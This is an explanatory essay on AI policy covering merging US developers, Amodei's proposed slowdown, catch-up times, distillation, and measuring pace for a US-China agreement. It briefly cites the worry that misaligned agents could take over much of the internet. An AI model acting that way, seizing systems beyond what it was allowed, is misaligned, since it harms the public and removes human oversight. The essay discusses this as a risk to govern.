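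Merging US developers into one government project would pool their computing power, which might increase the American lead over China and give the US more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might merge its own developers in response, and a large government project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. A project created to beat China could also be politically hard to stop.

The security argument is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more effort. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China.

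Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No competing Western developer would be left to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closer to the government, which would make a coup easier. Rules could require the project to share its models and accept oversight, but it might be able to ignore those rules once it was powerful enough. Mainly because of this concentration of power, Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would be harmful, but insists that nobody should be confident either way.

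Some readers objected that Forethought compares one project with several on the same date. If pooled chips made the single project faster, it would be more capable on that date, and so more dangerous and more worth stealing from. These readers would instead compare the two arrangements at the same level of capability. For example, if a single project would reach AGI in 2028 and separate companies in 2030, the companies would have two more years to improve their security and safety methods before facing the same risks.

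This objection weakens the case for merging if a merger speeds up AI. Other readers expected a merger to slow AI down, as they believe happened when nuclear fusion research became centralised. If they are right, the same comparison favours the single project, because it would have the extra years. The argument therefore depends on whether pooled chips would speed up AI more than bureaucracy and lost competition would slow it down, which Forethought leaves open.

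Another argument for having few projects is that each one adds to the chance of disaster. If each project independently has a 2% chance of building a catastrophic AI, the chance that at least one of eight projects does so is about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸). Developers use similar methods, so the chances would not really be independent, and the true difference in risk between one project and eight is probably smaller.

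Forethought also disputes that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Sutton's theory of sunk costs weakens this argument, because competing developers may keep raising their spending until no profit is left.

A leader could instead pull away after automating its research. To prevent this, Forethought suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rate in the meek-models paper, where the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, that would limit its lead to

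ln 10 / ln 14 ≈ 0.87 years,

or about ten and a half months. Frontier developers are closer together than that at present, so the rule would only matter if the leader began to pull away.

### The request for an extra year or two

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive based a proposal to slow AI development on his timeline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

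He proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and governments would then seek an agreement with countries such as China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him within a day. But President Trump refused to slow down, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

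Amodei recognised that the American lead limits what the first two steps can achieve. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead. He had hoped for a larger lead in early 2025, when, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he wanted to use export controls to keep the US two years ahead of China and spend part of that time on safety.

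The limit is easiest to see if the leaders stop completely. Let ℓ be a follower's lag in months, and let *a* be the share of its pace that it would keep with nothing to copy. While the lag is steady, the follower moves as fast as the leader, so copying must provide the remaining 1 − *a*. Suppose, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, that copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. When the leader stops, the follower catches up more and more slowly, because less is left to copy. It draws level after

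*T* = ℓ × ln(1/*a*) / (1 − *a*)

months. If *a* is close to 1, this is simply ℓ.

| Follower | Lag | Months to draw level if it keeps its full pace | If it keeps half | If it keeps a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rival with a closed model | 1.6 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Best open-weight model | 4 months | 4 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Chinese developers, on a longer estimate | 7 months | 7 | 9.7 | 12.9 |

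A two-year pause is longer than any of these times, and a one-year pause is longer than all but one. If only the leaders stopped for a year, they would probably lose their lead, unless followers can make very little progress on their own.

Amodei asks companies to slow down rather than stop, but either way, the leaders can delay their progress only by the length of their lead before a follower catches up. If the leaders work at half speed while a follower works at full speed, a four-month lead lasts eight months, but this delays the leaders' progress by only four months.

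The number of developers at the frontier depends heavily on who has to stop. The next table is based on the August 2026 scores and assumes a nine-month pause, with followers continuing at full pace. The count includes Anthropic, OpenAI and every developer that reaches the level at which those two stopped.

| Who stops | Developers at or above that level after nine months |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI only | 8 |
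| All American developers, including Google DeepMind | 5 |
| Every developer | 2 |

The first kind of pause lets many newcomers reach the frontier, while an international pause leaves it unchanged. These figures are rough, and GPT-6 Astra has since widened the gap, which would add some months to the catch-up times. If followers slowed to half their pace, the slowest of the eight would need about ten months to catch up, based on the August scores.

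### Keeping a lead while slowing down

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China depends on American progress more than its seven-month lag suggests. Chinese companies distill American models, reuse proven methods, and buy training data and practice environments once prices fall. ChinaTalk estimates that without these shortcuts they would be 13–14 months behind. This implies they would need between 7 and 14 months to catch up if American developers paused, which is close to the range in the table above.

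The estimate combines two less certain calculations by the Institute for Progress: that leading American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes about half of that lead. The evidence for distillation's effect comes largely from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several months.

American companies could lengthen the catch-up time by making their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect outputs to train rival models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% fall in the data these customers collect. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

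These defences have weaknesses. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the model's actions. A follower can test whether that code works and train on the results.

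Another option is to keep building models but release them later. If copying saves Chinese developers six months and American companies delay each release by six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay about the same or grow. But the leading companies would keep improving their models internally, so a release delay wouldn't provide Amodei's extra year before dangerous models exist. It would also leave the public and smaller developers with older tools.

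Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, that compute can run more AI researchers and experiments, so the US could slow down for a while and still move faster later. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US can't. If five American developers split their country's chips equally and China combined all its chips, each American developer would have only 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project. This is a reason to merge American developers, or at least to let them cooperate during a slowdown.

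Even a large lead may not persuade the US to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the US was only six to nine months ahead and that every month counted. If officials always want a larger lead, extending it through better export controls won't make them more willing to slow down for safety.

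### Agreements and measurement

Others conclude that China has to slow down too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

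Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the US should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. That refusal is a problem for any simple freeze. Chinese companies would object to the freeze in the table because it would leave Anthropic and OpenAI as the only developers at the frontier.

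Export controls may not stop a follower from racing to catch up when the leader pauses. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a race between two players, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but not if it only has fewer chips. If that is right, telling Beijing about dangerous incidents could help an agreement more than stricter controls would, although controls would still slow China down if the agreement failed.

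An agreement also needs something both sides can measure. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved and proposed using perplexity to measure pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

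That measure would miss most of the leading companies' current development work. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take a projected 7% by late 2026, with post-training rising to 55%. A company could use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research without changing their perplexity. Gaps in loss also tend to shrink as models improve, so small differences in perplexity could correspond to large differences in ability.

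### What companies had done by December 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would require companies to wait 60–90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

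Lifland reports what these measures would do in the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose its place in the market even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

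How much Anthropic loses by slowing down depends on whether its rivals also slow down, and Google had not. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

A two-month delay is longer than the typical seven-week lead among the top developers, so a company that waited that long on its own would probably fall behind. If the law applied to every American frontier developer, it would change their order less, but it could still shorten their lead over China by a few months. It might also help companies behind the frontier, because a model that only matches the leader's existing model may not count as significantly more capable and so may not have to wait.

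Critics expect regulation to keep newcomers out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says rules made for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. Anthropic can afford evaluators, audits and risk assessments more easily than a laboratory founded in 2026. A start-up far behind the frontier might not have to pay for any of this at first, but would once it caught up.
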